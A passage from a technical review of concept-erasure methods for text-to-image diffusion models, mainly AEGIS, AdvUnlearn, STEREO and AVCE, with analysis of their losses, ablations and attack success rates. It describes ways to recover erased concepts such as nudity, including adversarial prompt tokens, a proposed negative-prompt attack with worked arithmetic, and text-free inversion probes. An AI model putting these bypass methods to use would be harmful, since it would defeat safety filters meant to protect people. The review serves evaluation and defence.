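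Early in training, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AET}}$ and the maximisation in the minimax formula both favour subtracting a direction similar to the concept's own. But $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AET}}$ penalises a direction that is too long, whereas the objective being maximised grows without limit as the direction gets longer. Implementing the minimax formula literally would therefore give a different method from the one in the pseudocode.

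### Does the AET push harder than ESD?

A simple calculation, which doesn't appear in Li and colleagues' paper, shows that the AET loss pulls the model towards the concept. This counts against the natural explanation for AEGIS's robustness, that a moving target keeps driving the model further away.

Let $a$ be the frozen model's prediction for the AET, $e_0$ the original prediction for the concept's name, and $e$ the edited model's current prediction for the name. The AET loss is $\|a - e\|^2 + \|a - e_0\|^2$. If $a$ could take any value, the loss would be lowest at the midpoint, $a = (e + e_0)/2$.

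This raises a problem for the claim about the centre of the concept. The loss contains the two predictions for the name but no information about "sexual", "erotic" or any other related word. Before training starts, the two predictions are identical, so the best possible AET reproduces the model's response to the name. If the search ended at this stage and the AET were then kept fixed, it would at best give ESD's target.

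Now suppose that each prediction is a single number. The unconditional prediction is 0 and stays there, the original prediction for the name is 3, and $\eta = 1$. ESD's target is then $-3$. Suppose also that training alternates between finding the best AET and matching the resulting target exactly:

| Round | Edited model's prediction for the name | Best prediction for the AET | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
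| 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| Limit | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first round produces the same target as ESD. Once the model has matched it, the midpoint between the original and current predictions is zero, so the AET no longer represents the concept. The next target therefore brings the model back to the unconditional prediction. The values then swing less and less and settle at $-1$, a third of the way from the unconditional prediction to ESD's target.

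Real weight updates are small, so the model wouldn't jump between targets like this. In the same one-number setting, gradual training would move the prediction from 3 towards $-1$ and stop there, without reaching $-3$. For other strengths $\eta$, training would stop at $-\eta/(2+\eta)$ times the original direction, whereas ESD would stop at $-\eta$ times that direction.

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group, measure the strength of the push from the original prediction, so a strength of 1 reaches the unconditional prediction and anything above 1 goes past it. On their scale, ESD at $\eta = 1$ has a strength of 2, and the AET's resting point has a strength of 4/3.

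The calculation best fits ESD with the AET, which trains on the concept's name. Full AEGIS trains on an adversarial prompt, and the prediction for the name changes only because the model uses the same weights for both prompts. If the prediction for the name doesn't change at all, the best AET stays at 3 and the target for the adversarial prompt stays at $-3$, as in ESD. If the prediction for the name moves half as far as the one for the adversarial prompt, the target settles at $-1.8$. The target is no stronger than ESD's in either case.

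As long as the search optimises its loss as intended, a stronger push along the name's own direction can't explain the improvement in attack success rates. This doesn't cast doubt on the measured rates themselves.

### What else could explain the improvement

The real AET can't produce every prediction, because it is one learned token in front of the concept's name, and the frozen model may not produce a prediction halfway between a springer and its opposite for any such token. Suppose the lowest prediction the token can produce is 2. When the midpoint is 0, the best available AET gives 2 and the target is $-2$. This target is closer to ESD's than the calculation suggests, but still no stronger than ESD's.

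The search is also slow and noisy. Each step depends on one latent at one timestep and moves every number in the token by the same amount. If the AET lags behind the edited model, it may still represent the concept after the midpoint has moved away, which would again keep the target close to ESD's. An inexact step could occasionally overshoot and produce a stronger target, but the loss would then pull the AET back.

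The one-number calculation leaves out changes in other directions. A random token can alter the setting, colours or composition of a picture, so subtracting the AET's direction may remove more than subtracting the direction of the name. If some of these changes are shared by other ways of depicting nudity, training on them could affect wordings that ESD misses, and the random starting token might then matter more than the search.

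CeFlune, an erasure method from Li, Liu and colleagues, provides some evidence against the need for such changes. It pushes the prediction along the concept's direction, while a separate loss penalises changes at right angles to it. They report that CeFlune had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared, averaged over five attacks. But CeFlune also selects which parts of the network to edit and controls their internal responses, which may explain its robustness.

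Changing the target during training could also help in itself. The AET carries over from one iteration to the next, and the strongest targets come early, so training could reach different weights than it would with a fixed target, even if both models respond similarly to the concept's name. Random variation alone shouldn't make much difference, because under a squared loss, a model given slightly different targets for the same input tends to settle near their average.

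A simpler possibility is that ESD with the AET damaged the model more widely. If this version had become worse at drawing people in general, it would also have produced less nudity. The table that introduces it gives attack success rates but no retention measure. Retention scores for full AEGIS can't settle the question, because full AEGIS also limits changes to the weights. A difference in which layers the two versions of ESD trained could have a similar effect, since the original ESD doesn't change the cross-attention layers when erasing nudity.

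The results without an attack suggest that the AET affects more wordings. Adding the AET to ESD reduced the share of benchmark prompts that produced nudity from 20.42% to 6.38%. Many of these prompts never mention nudity, so training affected more than the prompts that name the concept. This result could come from better coverage of related wordings, a shift in some other direction or general damage to the model.

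### Experiments that could separate these explanations

The easiest check is to record the frozen model's prediction for the AET throughout training, since AEGIS already computes it at every iteration. One could then split the prediction's direction into a component along the name's direction and a component perpendicular to it. A large component along the name's direction would mean that the search isn't behaving as expected from its loss, while a large perpendicular component would support the idea that the token removes something else.

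A set of controls could then replace the AET in ESD's target and leave everything else the same, including the layers, the number of updates and the latents:

| What the target subtracts | What the control tests | What a match with the AET would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's name, with $\eta = 1/3$ | the resting point from the calculation | a weaker fixed push is enough |
| The midpoint direction, computed directly from the predictions | a moving target without a learned token | the movement of the target matters |
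| The name with a new random token in front at each update | variation without a search | the search is unnecessary |
| The average direction of the five words | a simple estimate of the concept's centre | Li and colleagues' original explanation is right |

Each control would need several training runs and a retention measure as well as an attack. If the random token matched the AET, a developer could skip the search and its computation. If the average of the five words matched it, a fixed target would be enough, provided the developer could list the right words. STEREO already subtracts an average over several prompts, though it finds most of them by attacking the model.

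Testing the claim about related wordings would also require words not used in training. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) offers a useful example. For each concept, it uses 1,000 English training prompts, 100 test prompts of the same kind, and 100 English test prompts with different wording. It adds another 100 prompts in Chinese for Z-Image, an image generator that accepts the language. A vision-language model checks whether each image shows the erased concept. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) also reports separate scores for paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and optimised attacks.

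Such a test of AEGIS could erase "nudity" and measure the result on two groups of words. The first would be words for which the original model often produces nudity. The second would be words that are close to "nudity" in the noise predictions but rarely produce it. If the AET covers the centre of the concept, images for the first group should no longer show nudity, and images for the second should change little. If the training causes general damage, images for both groups should deteriorate.

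The calculation held the unconditional prediction at zero, but training could change it. AEGIS's loss doesn't train this prediction directly, but the same weights produce the model's predictions for the prompts and for the empty prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes methods that interfere with the model's guidance towards a concept from those that make the model less likely to generate it even without guidance. A further control would be to generate many images with an empty prompt before and after training with each method, and count how many contain nudity. This would show whether the AET changes the model's default output more than ESD does.

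## AEGIS: protecting other concepts, and results under attack

AEGIS protects other concepts by limiting how far the weights move from their original values, and needs no retention prompts. In tests by Li and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity on only 8.45% of prompts, while the FID rose from 16.70 to 17.43. Most of that robustness comes from the adversarial erasure target (AET). AEGIS's lead over earlier work is smaller than it looks because the main comparison uses a weak version of AdvUnlearn. The tests also leave out CCE, the attack that worked best against AdvUnlearn.

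### A penalty that applies only during conflicts

The retention loss is half the squared distance between the current weights and the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Its gradient, $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$, points from the original weights to the current ones. Write $g_e$ for the gradient of the erasing loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so if $g_e$ and $g_r$ point in broadly opposite directions, the next erasing step takes the weights further from where they started. Li and colleagues call this a conflict, and AEGIS applies the penalty only then:

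$$\hat g = \begin{cases} g_e & \text{if } \langle g_e, g_r\rangle \ge 0 \\[4pt] g_e - \omega\,\dfrac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r & \text{if } \langle g_e, g_r\rangle < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\langle g_e, g_r\rangle$ is the inner product, which is negative when $g_e$ and $g_r$ conflict, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

In a model with two weights, if $g_e = (2,0)$ and $g_r = (-1,1)$, their inner product is $-2$ and $\|g_r\|^2$ is 2. At full strength, the rule therefore adds one copy of $g_r$, and the update is $(2,0) + (-1,1) = (1,1)$. At half strength, it adds half of $g_r$, and the update is $(1.5, 0.5)$.

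The full-strength update is at right angles to $g_r$, so it moves the weights around the original point instead of away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the plain erasing step raises the squared distance to that point from 2 to 2.44, while the full-strength update raises it only to 2.02.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe a different rule, which removes the part of the retention gradient that opposes erasure. In this example, that rule would give $(2,1)$, which keeps the full step in the erasing direction. The formula and pseudocode instead remove part of the erasing gradient, which protects the original weights but weakens the erasure somewhat.

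Conflicts are normal during training because the displacement $\theta - \theta_0$ is the sum of all earlier steps, and a conflict only means that the new step continues in the same general direction. If every step had the same gradient, full strength would cancel the second step completely. Li and colleagues therefore start $\omega$ at 0 and say that it grows as conflicts appear.

The update formula doesn't do this. At each conflicting iteration, it moves $\omega$ by 0.1 in the direction that should lower the erasing loss. If the previous iteration also had a conflict, it lowers $\omega$, because a weaker penalty lets erasure go faster. It raises $\omega$ only when the previous erasing step was heading back towards the original weights. This assumes that $g_r$ barely changes between iterations, which is reasonable after the first few. A long run of conflicts would therefore switch the penalty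 off.

Li and colleagues also tried eight sizes for this 0.1 step, from 0.01 to 100. Because $\omega$ must stay between 0 and 1, any step of 1 or more moves it straight to 0 or 1, which makes four of the eight settings the same method.

Penalising weight change has two advantages over using retention prompts. The developer doesn't have to choose a set of prompts, and the model can't accidentally relearn the erased concept from one of them. AdvUnlearn needs a filter to prevent this relearning.

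However, distance between weights is a crude measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. If a model's output is $100w_1 + w_2$, changing either weight by 0.1 adds the same penalty, but changing $w_1$ affects the output 100 times as much. The penalty also gives no extra protection to concepts close to the erased one, where Bui and colleagues found most of the damage. Li and colleagues measured retention only with FID and CLIP scores on everyday COCO scenes, so their results don't show what happened to other painters after they erased Van Gogh.

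### Two theorems about the rule

According to Theorem 4.1, if the erasing loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, training keeps lowering that loss until the loss reaches a minimum or the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The geometry behind this is sound, because the modified update never points against $g_e$.

The theorem assumes a single fixed loss, but AEGIS changes the adversarial prompt and the target at every iteration, which changes the loss. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Li and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately and can therefore change the update's direction. They acknowledge that U-Net training isn't convex and offer both theorems as design guidance.

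Theorem 4.2 is meant to show that the rule helps retention. It compares the retention loss after a modified step with the loss after an ordinary one. It assumes that the retention loss has curvature of at least $\ell$ along the erasing gradient and at most $L$ in any direction, with $\ell < L$. For a learning rate $\alpha$, one of its conditions is

$$\ell \;\ge\; L\,\frac{\|g_e - g_r\|^2}{\|g_e + g_r\|^2} + \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

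The learning rate in the experiments was $10^{-5}$, so $2/\alpha$ is 200,000. The retention loss is quadratic with a curvature of 1 in every direction, so it can't meet the condition unless the learning rate is at least 2.

The condition fails for any other penalty too. In a conflict, $\|g_e - g_r\|$ is larger than $\|g_e + g_r\|$, so the fraction is greater than 1. In the two-weight example, it is $10/2 = 5$. The theorem then requires $\ell$ to be more than five times $L$, which contradicts its assumption that $\ell$ is smaller than $L$. Without a conflict, the theorem isn't needed because the rule changes nothing.

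The conclusion still holds for this penalty, for a simpler reason. The rule removes some or all of the part of the step that points directly away from the original weights, so a single modified step always ends closer to them than an ordinary step would, which explains the difference between 2.02 and 2.44. However, distance between weights does not directly measure image quality.

### Results on two versions of Stable Diffusion

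Li and colleagues erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then ran three text attacks:

| Erased concept | Version | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | Original FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.4 | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 16.70 |
| Van Gogh | 1.4 | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.25 | 16.70 |
| Church | 1.4 | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 | 16.70 |
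| Nudity | 2.1 | 35.92% | 26.76% | 12.68% | 17.08 | 16.15 |
| Van Gogh | 2.1 | 40% | 28% | 22% | 16.68 | 16.15 |
| Church | 2.1 | 34% | 16% | 24% | 16.69 | 16.15 |

On version 1.4, the closest competitor to AEGIS for nudity was SalUn, which edits only the weights most relevant to the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against SalUn 11.27% of the time, but SalUn's FID was 33.62. STEREO came next, with an attack success rate of 14.08% and an FID of 18.27. The gap between STEREO and AEGIS was much wider under P4D, which succeeded 45.77% of the time against STEREO and 12.06% against AEGIS.

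P4D was the most successful attack in every row. This is a little surprising because AEGIS trains its adversarial prompt on the same loss that P4D uses. But AEGIS takes one search step per weight update, while the test attacks take 40 steps against the finished model. An attacker can try all three attacks and keep whichever works, so 36% is a better guide to Van Gogh's protection than 12%.

AEGIS did much worse on version 2.1. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity on 38 of 142 prompts, compared with 12 on version 1.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data leave its concepts more entangled. But for nudity, none of the other seven methods they tested on both versions got noticeably worse under this attack. The attack's success rate went from 73.24% to 73.94% against ESD, and fell from 64.79% to 58.45% against AdvUnlearn. Methods that already fail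 on most prompts have less room to get worse, which may explain some of the contrast. The step sizes chosen for version 1.4 may also have suited version 2.1 less well. On version 2.1, the attack still succeeded less than half as often against AEGIS as against the next best method.

Training AEGIS took 2.01 hours on one Nvidia RTX A6000, compared with 1.01 hours for ESD. Li and colleagues measured 5.43 hours for the one-step version of AdvUnlearn and 31.23 hours for the full version. AEGIS saves time by taking single search steps and by not running the model on retention prompts. It is still slower than S-GRACE, which Yin and colleagues trained in four minutes.

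### How much the target contributes

Li and colleagues tested the AET in three settings, each time erasing nudity from version 1.4 and attacking with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Method | ASR without the AET | ASR with the AET |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn, U-Net version | 64.79% | 5.63% |
| AEGIS | 52.11% | 8.45% |

The drops are between 44 and 59 percentage points, far larger than chance would produce on 142 prompts. This is the best evidence that the choice of target affects robustness, because most of each method stays the same within its row.

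The third row also gives some evidence that the AET doesn't work by damaging the model. With the same retention rule, AEGIS had an FID of 17.54 without the AET and 17.43 with it, and a CLIP score of 0.305 in both cases, so the AET did no measurable harm to images of everyday scenes. Neither score would reveal a narrower problem, such as worse images of people in swimwear.

Other versions of AEGIS show what the retention rule adds:

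| Version | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| COCO retention prompts instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| Weight penalty without the conflict rule | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| Penalty strength $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |

The weight penalty did slightly better than retention prompts on all three measures, so AEGIS doesn't seem to need the prompts. Removing the conflict rule made everything worse, including FID. This is odd because applying the penalty all the time should keep the model closer to the original. The result may depend on how heavily this version weighted the penalty, which Li and colleagues don't specify.

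AEGIS also claims that adjusting $\omega$ during training improves robustness and retention compared with fixing it at 1. The table supports only the robustness claim, and weakly, since 12 attacks succeeded with the adjustment and 20 without it. The fixed version has a slightly better FID and CLIP score. It still erased nudity, which suggests that real gradients vary a lot between iterations, since identical ones would have stalled it after the first step.

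### The comparison with AdvUnlearn

In their main table for nudity, Li and colleagues combine results from two versions of AdvUnlearn. They list an attack success rate of 64.79%, an FID of 19.34 and a CLIP score of 0.290. In the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues report the 64.79% for a version that trains the U-Net, which has an FID of 19.88. The FID and CLIP score in the table belong to the version they recommend, which trains the text encoder and has an attack success rate of 21.13%.

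The mix-up barely affects the retention comparison. What matters more is that readers see only the weaker version's attack success rate. The next table compares AEGIS with both versions, using UnlearnDiffAtk on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Erased concept | AEGIS | AdvUnlearn, U-Net | AdvUnlearn, text encoder | FID, AEGIS | FID, AdvUnlearn text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8.45% | 64.79% | 21.13% | 17.43 | 19.34 |
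| Van Gogh | 12% | 38% | 2% | 17.25 | 16.96 |
| Church | 6% | 58% | 6% | 19.06 | 18.06 |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 24% | 8% | 19.84 | 17.92 |
| Parachute | 16% | 52% | 14% | 17.78 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 6% | 40% | 4% | 17.26 | 17.26 |

AEGIS is clearly better than the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn on nudity, in both robustness and FID. It does worse on Van Gogh. On churches and garbage trucks, the two have tied attack success rates, but AdvUnlearn has a better FID. Across the four objects, the attack succeeded on 18 of 200 prompts against AEGIS and 16 of 200 against AdvUnlearn.

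Li and colleagues say they applied every method to the U-Net for a fair comparison. That makes sense for comparing training objectives. It also suits models with public weights, where anyone can undo the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, but not AEGIS, by restoring the original text encoder. A developer running a hosted service, however, can use either version of AdvUnlearn and would choose the stronger one. For such a developer, AEGIS's main advantages are better erasure of nudity and much shorter training.

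P4D results are harder to compare across the two papers. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues measured a 19.72% attack success rate against AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version, while Li and colleagues measured 12.06% against AEGIS. However, Li and colleagues' P4D seems to be a stronger attack, since its success rates are 1 to 18 points higher for the five other methods that appear in both papers. Its success rate against AdvUnlearn's text encoder might therefore be higher than 19.72%.

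### How far to trust the numbers

For nudity, 12 successes on 142 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts were tested, but not for variation between training runs. Results varied noticeably between runs with AdvAnchor, but Li and colleagues report only one figure for each setting.

The style and object tests have only 50 prompts per concept. For Van Gogh, AEGIS's 12% is six successful attacks, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 24%, and AdvUnlearn's 2% is one. A gap of five prompts could be due to chance, so AdvUnlearn's lead on Van Gogh is weak evidence. The difference on nudity, 12 successes against 30, is much less likely to be due to chance.

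Two of AEGIS's retention figures need checking. Its FID scores for parachutes and tench match AdvUnlearn's published scores to two decimal places, although the two methods edit different parts of the model. One match could be a coincidence, but two suggest a copying error.

The text of the AEGIS paper also does not match its tables in places. Li and colleagues write that removing the AET raises the attack success rate by 65.96%, but the table shows a rise of 43.66 points. They describe leads of 12 and 18 points over AdvUnlearn on Van Gogh, but those are the leads over STEREO. In an appendix, they attribute AEGIS's precision to a "reinforcement phase" and a "recovery phase", neither of which appears in the algorithm. These discrepancies do not show that the attack results are wrong, but they make an independent rerun more valuable than usual, and the code is public.

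### Attacks that Li and colleagues didn't try

The most important missing test is CCE, which Li and colleagues describe in their review of threats but don't run. Leaving it out can matter a lot, since AdvUnlearn resists text attacks much better than it resists CCE.

It is hard to predict how well AEGIS would withstand CCE. Like AdvUnlearn, it trains on a single learned token that stays attached to the concept's name, and CCE can search far beyond that. But AEGIS edits the U-Net, so CCE would have to work with an altered image generator, whereas AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder and leaves the generator unchanged. For nudity, CCE rarely succeeded against STEREO but usually succeeded against ESD, although both also edit the U-Net.

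Li and colleagues also didn't try an adaptive attack, one designed around the AET. The P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks they used insert tokens at the start of the prompt, which is where AEGIS places its own learned token during training. An attacker who knew this could put the tokens at the end or spread them through the prompt.

A simpler attack would exploit the negated target itself. Many image generators accept a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should avoid. Its noise prediction takes the place of the unconditional one in the guidance formula. In the springer example, the unconditional prediction is $(2,1)$ and AEGIS's target is $(0.9,-0.8)$. Suppose the edited model gives exactly that prediction for "English springer". With the breed's name as the negative prompt and an empty main prompt, the guided prediction is

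$$(0.9,-0.8) + 7.5 \times \big((2,1) - (0.9,-0.8)\big) = (9.15,\ 12.7)$$

The original model's guided prediction for "English springer" was $(9.5, 16)$. Prompting the edited model to avoid springers therefore gives roughly the same prediction as prompting the original model for one. The same arithmetic applies to ESD and any other method with a negated target.

This calculation assumes a perfect fit and an unchanged unconditional prediction. Real fine-tuning achieves neither, so the attack may fail in practice. But it would be an easy test to add, because it requires no optimisation or access to the weights.

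### Independent tests and newer models

The attack results for AEGIS seem to come only from its own paper so far. A June 2026 study of co-occurring concepts by Kim and colleagues compared their method with eleven others under UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and CCE. The eleven included AGE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO but not AEGIS.

Deng and colleagues name AEGIS among the robust methods in their October 2026 paper. They criticise such methods for acting mainly on the text encoder or the cross-attention layers, which leaves the rest of the network able to reconstruct the concept. This criticism applies less to AEGIS than to AdvUnlearn or RECE, because AEGIS fine-tunes the noise predictor itself. But its erasing loss still depends entirely on text prompts, so the training never directly tests what the network can generate without them.

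Both models in the AEGIS tests are also old. Gao, Lu and colleagues say in *EraseAnything* that erasure methods designed for models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 transfer poorly to Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. These newer models use a transformer instead of a U-Net and learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards an image rather than the noise itself. A developer could build a negated target from these predictions in the same way, by subtracting the direction of a learned embedding. But the sharp decline between versions 1.4 and 2.1, which are much more alike, is a reason to doubt that AEGIS's settings would carry over.

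Deng and colleagues tested their own method on Stable Diffusion XL and Flux. It searches for embeddings that revive the erased concept, as STEREO does, and then edits the model at a point that summarises them. The edit gives every erased concept the same fixed target, the model's response to an empty prompt, so the results don't show whether an optimised target would help on these models.

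## Attacks that do not go through the text prompt

A model that no longer responds to any known wording for a concept may still be able to generate it. AdvUnlearn, STEREO and AEGIS all train on prompts or embeddings, so low success rates under text attacks can't rule this out. Some tests therefore give the erased model an empty prompt. In 2026, one such test recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn and STEREO models more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that erasure through prompts leaves much of a model's ability to generate images intact. It is weaker evidence that the model retains the erased concept, because a capable image generator can also reconstruct pictures of things it never learned. None of the studies below tested AEGIS.

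### Why an empty prompt changes the test

With an empty prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions are identical, so guidance has no effect and the image depends only on the unconditional prediction.

The losses in ESD and AEGIS don't train the unconditional prediction. In the springer example, ESD trains the model to predict $(1,-1)$ for "English springer", while the unconditional prediction stays at $(2,1)$. If the original model would finish a half-noised picture of a springer without any prompt, the edited model may well do the same. Optimising the target doesn't change this, because the AET also affects only what the model should predict for a prompt. It therefore acts directly on the links between words and pictures, and any loss of visual knowledge is a side effect of the two sharing weights.

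The text-free probes all start from a picture of the erased concept. Someone who already has the picture gains little by making the model reproduce it, so these probes are more useful as tests of what the model retains after erasure than as practical attacks.

### Text-free inversion and the untrained network

Inversion runs image generation in reverse to estimate the starting noise from which the model would produce a particular picture. The probe then checks whether the erased model, given that noise and an empty prompt, generates an image that a classifier recognises as the erased concept.

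*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve erasure methods this way. It recovered Van Gogh's style from 70% of pictures with ESD, 70% with AdvUnlearn and 44% with STEREO, and concluded that current methods merely obscure concepts.

Five months later, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same probe on an untrained U-Net with random weights. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style from 60% of pictures and Taylor Swift's face from 88%. The Van Gogh rate was higher than the rate for the STEREO model. A high recovery rate under TINA is therefore not, on its own, evidence that knowledge survived erasure.

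In the false recoveries from the untrained network, the overall size of the numbers in the latent collapsed as noise replaced the picture, when it should have grown at a predictable rate. TINA+ penalises paths on which this size falls far below its expected value. The penalty cut both false recovery rates to 0%, while the results for erased models changed much less. For Van Gogh, recovery went from 70% to 60% with ESD, from 70% to 68% with AdvUnlearn and from 44% to 46% with STEREO.

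The next table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, the text attack that most papers use. The figures for the unedited model come from *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by mostly the same researchers.

| Model | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, TINA+ | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 76% |
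| ESD | 76.05% | 86.44% | 32% | 60% |
| SalUn | 13.38% | 73.73% | not tested | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24% | 92.37% | 2% | 68% |
| STEREO | 25.35% | 97.46% | 0% | 46% |

AdvUnlearn's recommended version edits only the text encoder, so with an empty prompt the probe tests an almost unedited model. The AdvUnlearn row is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it appears. STEREO is a fairer test because it edits the U-Net. TINA+ recovered four kinds of object from STEREO models 66–80% of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk never exceeded 10%. After STEREO had erased three celebrities, all five text attacks failed every time, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift from 94% of pictures, Adam Lambert from 64% and Elon Musk from 46%.

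The problem also occurs in models without a U-Net. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based image generator. The erased model drew no recognisable parachutes from ordinary prompts, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures.

An untrained network is a weak control, though, because it can't generate images at all. A working image generator that was never trained on the concept would be a much stronger one. Image-editing tools use inversion to reconstruct photographs, including photographs of people and places the model has never seen. Even after Van Gogh has been erased, a model that can still draw thick brushstrokes and swirling skies might reconstruct one of his paintings from the right noise.

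Pham and colleagues ran this kind of control for textual inversion, but the published controls for TINA+ cover only the untrained network, and only for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. The differences between the three celebrities are weak evidence that knowledge of them survived erasure, since a model with only a general ability to draw faces should reconstruct all three about equally well. But each celebrity's result comes from a separately erased model, so the differences may instead reflect how much damage each edit caused.

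Xiang and colleagues also examined the internal activations of ESD models that had each erased one object: churches, parachutes, garbage trucks or tench. The activations formed a separate cluster for each object, which they take as a sign that the probe reaches knowledge of the concept. However, they used a different model for each object, so the clusters could reflect differences between the models. Even a single model would respond differently to noise that encodes a fish and noise that encodes a church.

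### Latent-space audits

Sharma and colleagues proposed a simpler audit in 2024. It adds some noise to a picture of the concept, then uses the erased model with an empty prompt to remove the noise. A classifier gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result shows the concept. A lower score suggests more thorough erasure.

Deng and colleagues ran this audit on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger and newer model, after erasing ten kinds of object at once. The classifier's confidence was 0.85 for ESD, 0.69 for AdvUnlearn and 0.62 for STEREO. For nudity, the scores were 0.87, 0.72 and 0.65. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which are designed to resist text attacks, did somewhat better than ESD, but with all three methods the model still usually completed the picture to show the erased concept.

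These scores are hard to interpret because the tables don't include a baseline for the unedited model. AdvUnlearn's score should be close to that baseline, since Deng and colleagues say they ran earlier methods with their recommended settings, which for AdvUnlearn leave the U-Net unchanged. Yet ESD, which does edit the U-Net, scored worse. Either ESD made the objects easier to complete, which would be odd, or the score depends on more than how much knowledge of the objects survives in the model.

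The partly noised image also contains some information about the erased concept. A model with no learned representation of golf balls might still complete a round white shape on grass. The audit has no control equivalent to the untrained network to measure how much this matters.

Two details of the scoring are confusing as well. Deng and colleagues average the results over six guidance strengths, but the strength should make no difference when the prompt is empty. They also report a "concept retrieval score", defined as the similarity between the finished picture and the original. A high score should therefore mean that the concept survived, but they treat it as a sign of removal, so the classifier's confidence is the safer measure.

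### Auditing-aware unlearning

Deng and colleagues designed their own method, AVCE, around the audit. It changes both the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, and the self-attention layers, which compare regions of the image and receive no text directly.

AVCE first searches for embeddings that are far from the embedding of the concept's name but make the original model respond as it does to that name. It summarises them in a single embedding, $c_s$, placed along their main shared direction. Unlike STEREO, it does this before editing the model, so it can't discover weaknesses that remain after the edit.

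The second stage edits the weights with formulas. In the cross-attention layers, $c_s$ gets the response that an empty prompt used to get, much as in UCE. In the self-attention layers, AVCE finds the internal features that are most active where the concept appears in the picture, and shrinks the layers' response to them. With one concept and the default strength, the response to a feature direction with a squared length of 3 shrinks to a quarter of what it was. The edit also weakens anything else that depends on the same direction.

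The last stage is fine-tuning, which alternates between the two kinds of layer. Let $\epsilon'_\theta$ be the edited model's prediction when its cross-attention layers have their original weights back. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon'_\theta(z_t, c_e)\big\|^2$$

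$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = \big\|\epsilon'_\theta(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon'_\theta(z_t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon'_\theta(z_t, c_s) - \epsilon'_\theta(z_t)\big\|^2$$

with a retention term for neutral prompts added to each. The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ is ordinary erasure with an empty prompt as the replacement target. The second discourages the model from relying on the cross-attention edit alone. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ then asks the self-attention layers to make the concept's name behave like an empty prompt even when the original cross-attention weights are back in place.

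On Stable Diffusion XL, AVCE did far better than the other methods on every measure of erasure:

| Test | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, recognised with no attack | 77.83% | 69.32% | 72.15% | 8.15% |
| Ten objects, UnlearnDiffAtk | 88.3% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 16.7% |
| Ten objects, audit confidence | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 85.6% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 13.5% |
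| Nudity, audit confidence | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The first row weakens the comparison for objects because STEREO's erasure had mostly failed before any attack or audit began. Its model still drew recognisable objects 72.15% of the time when prompted with their names, compared with 87.23% for the unedited model. The earlier methods may transfer badly to the larger model, or to erasing ten objects at once, so these rows are weak evidence of how robust those methods are when they work. AVCE's results are still good. Its FID was 14.87, compared with 11.92 for the original model and 15.02 for STEREO, and erasing 20 concepts took under 17 minutes.

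Deng and colleagues say that AVCE uses the audit's signal during erasure, and the audit is also their main evidence that the concept is gone. A good score might therefore mean only that the model has learned to pass this audit.

The losses overlap with the audit less than that description suggests. Suppose the model turns a noised image of a golf ball back into a golf ball in exactly the same way whether the prompt is empty or "golf ball". It would satisfy both loss terms for the concept's name but still fail the audit. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ even uses the retained empty-prompt response as its target. The good audit scores may therefore come mainly from shrinking the self-attention layers, but there are no results with individual stages removed to test this. Settings such as the shrinkage strength could also have been chosen to suit the audit.

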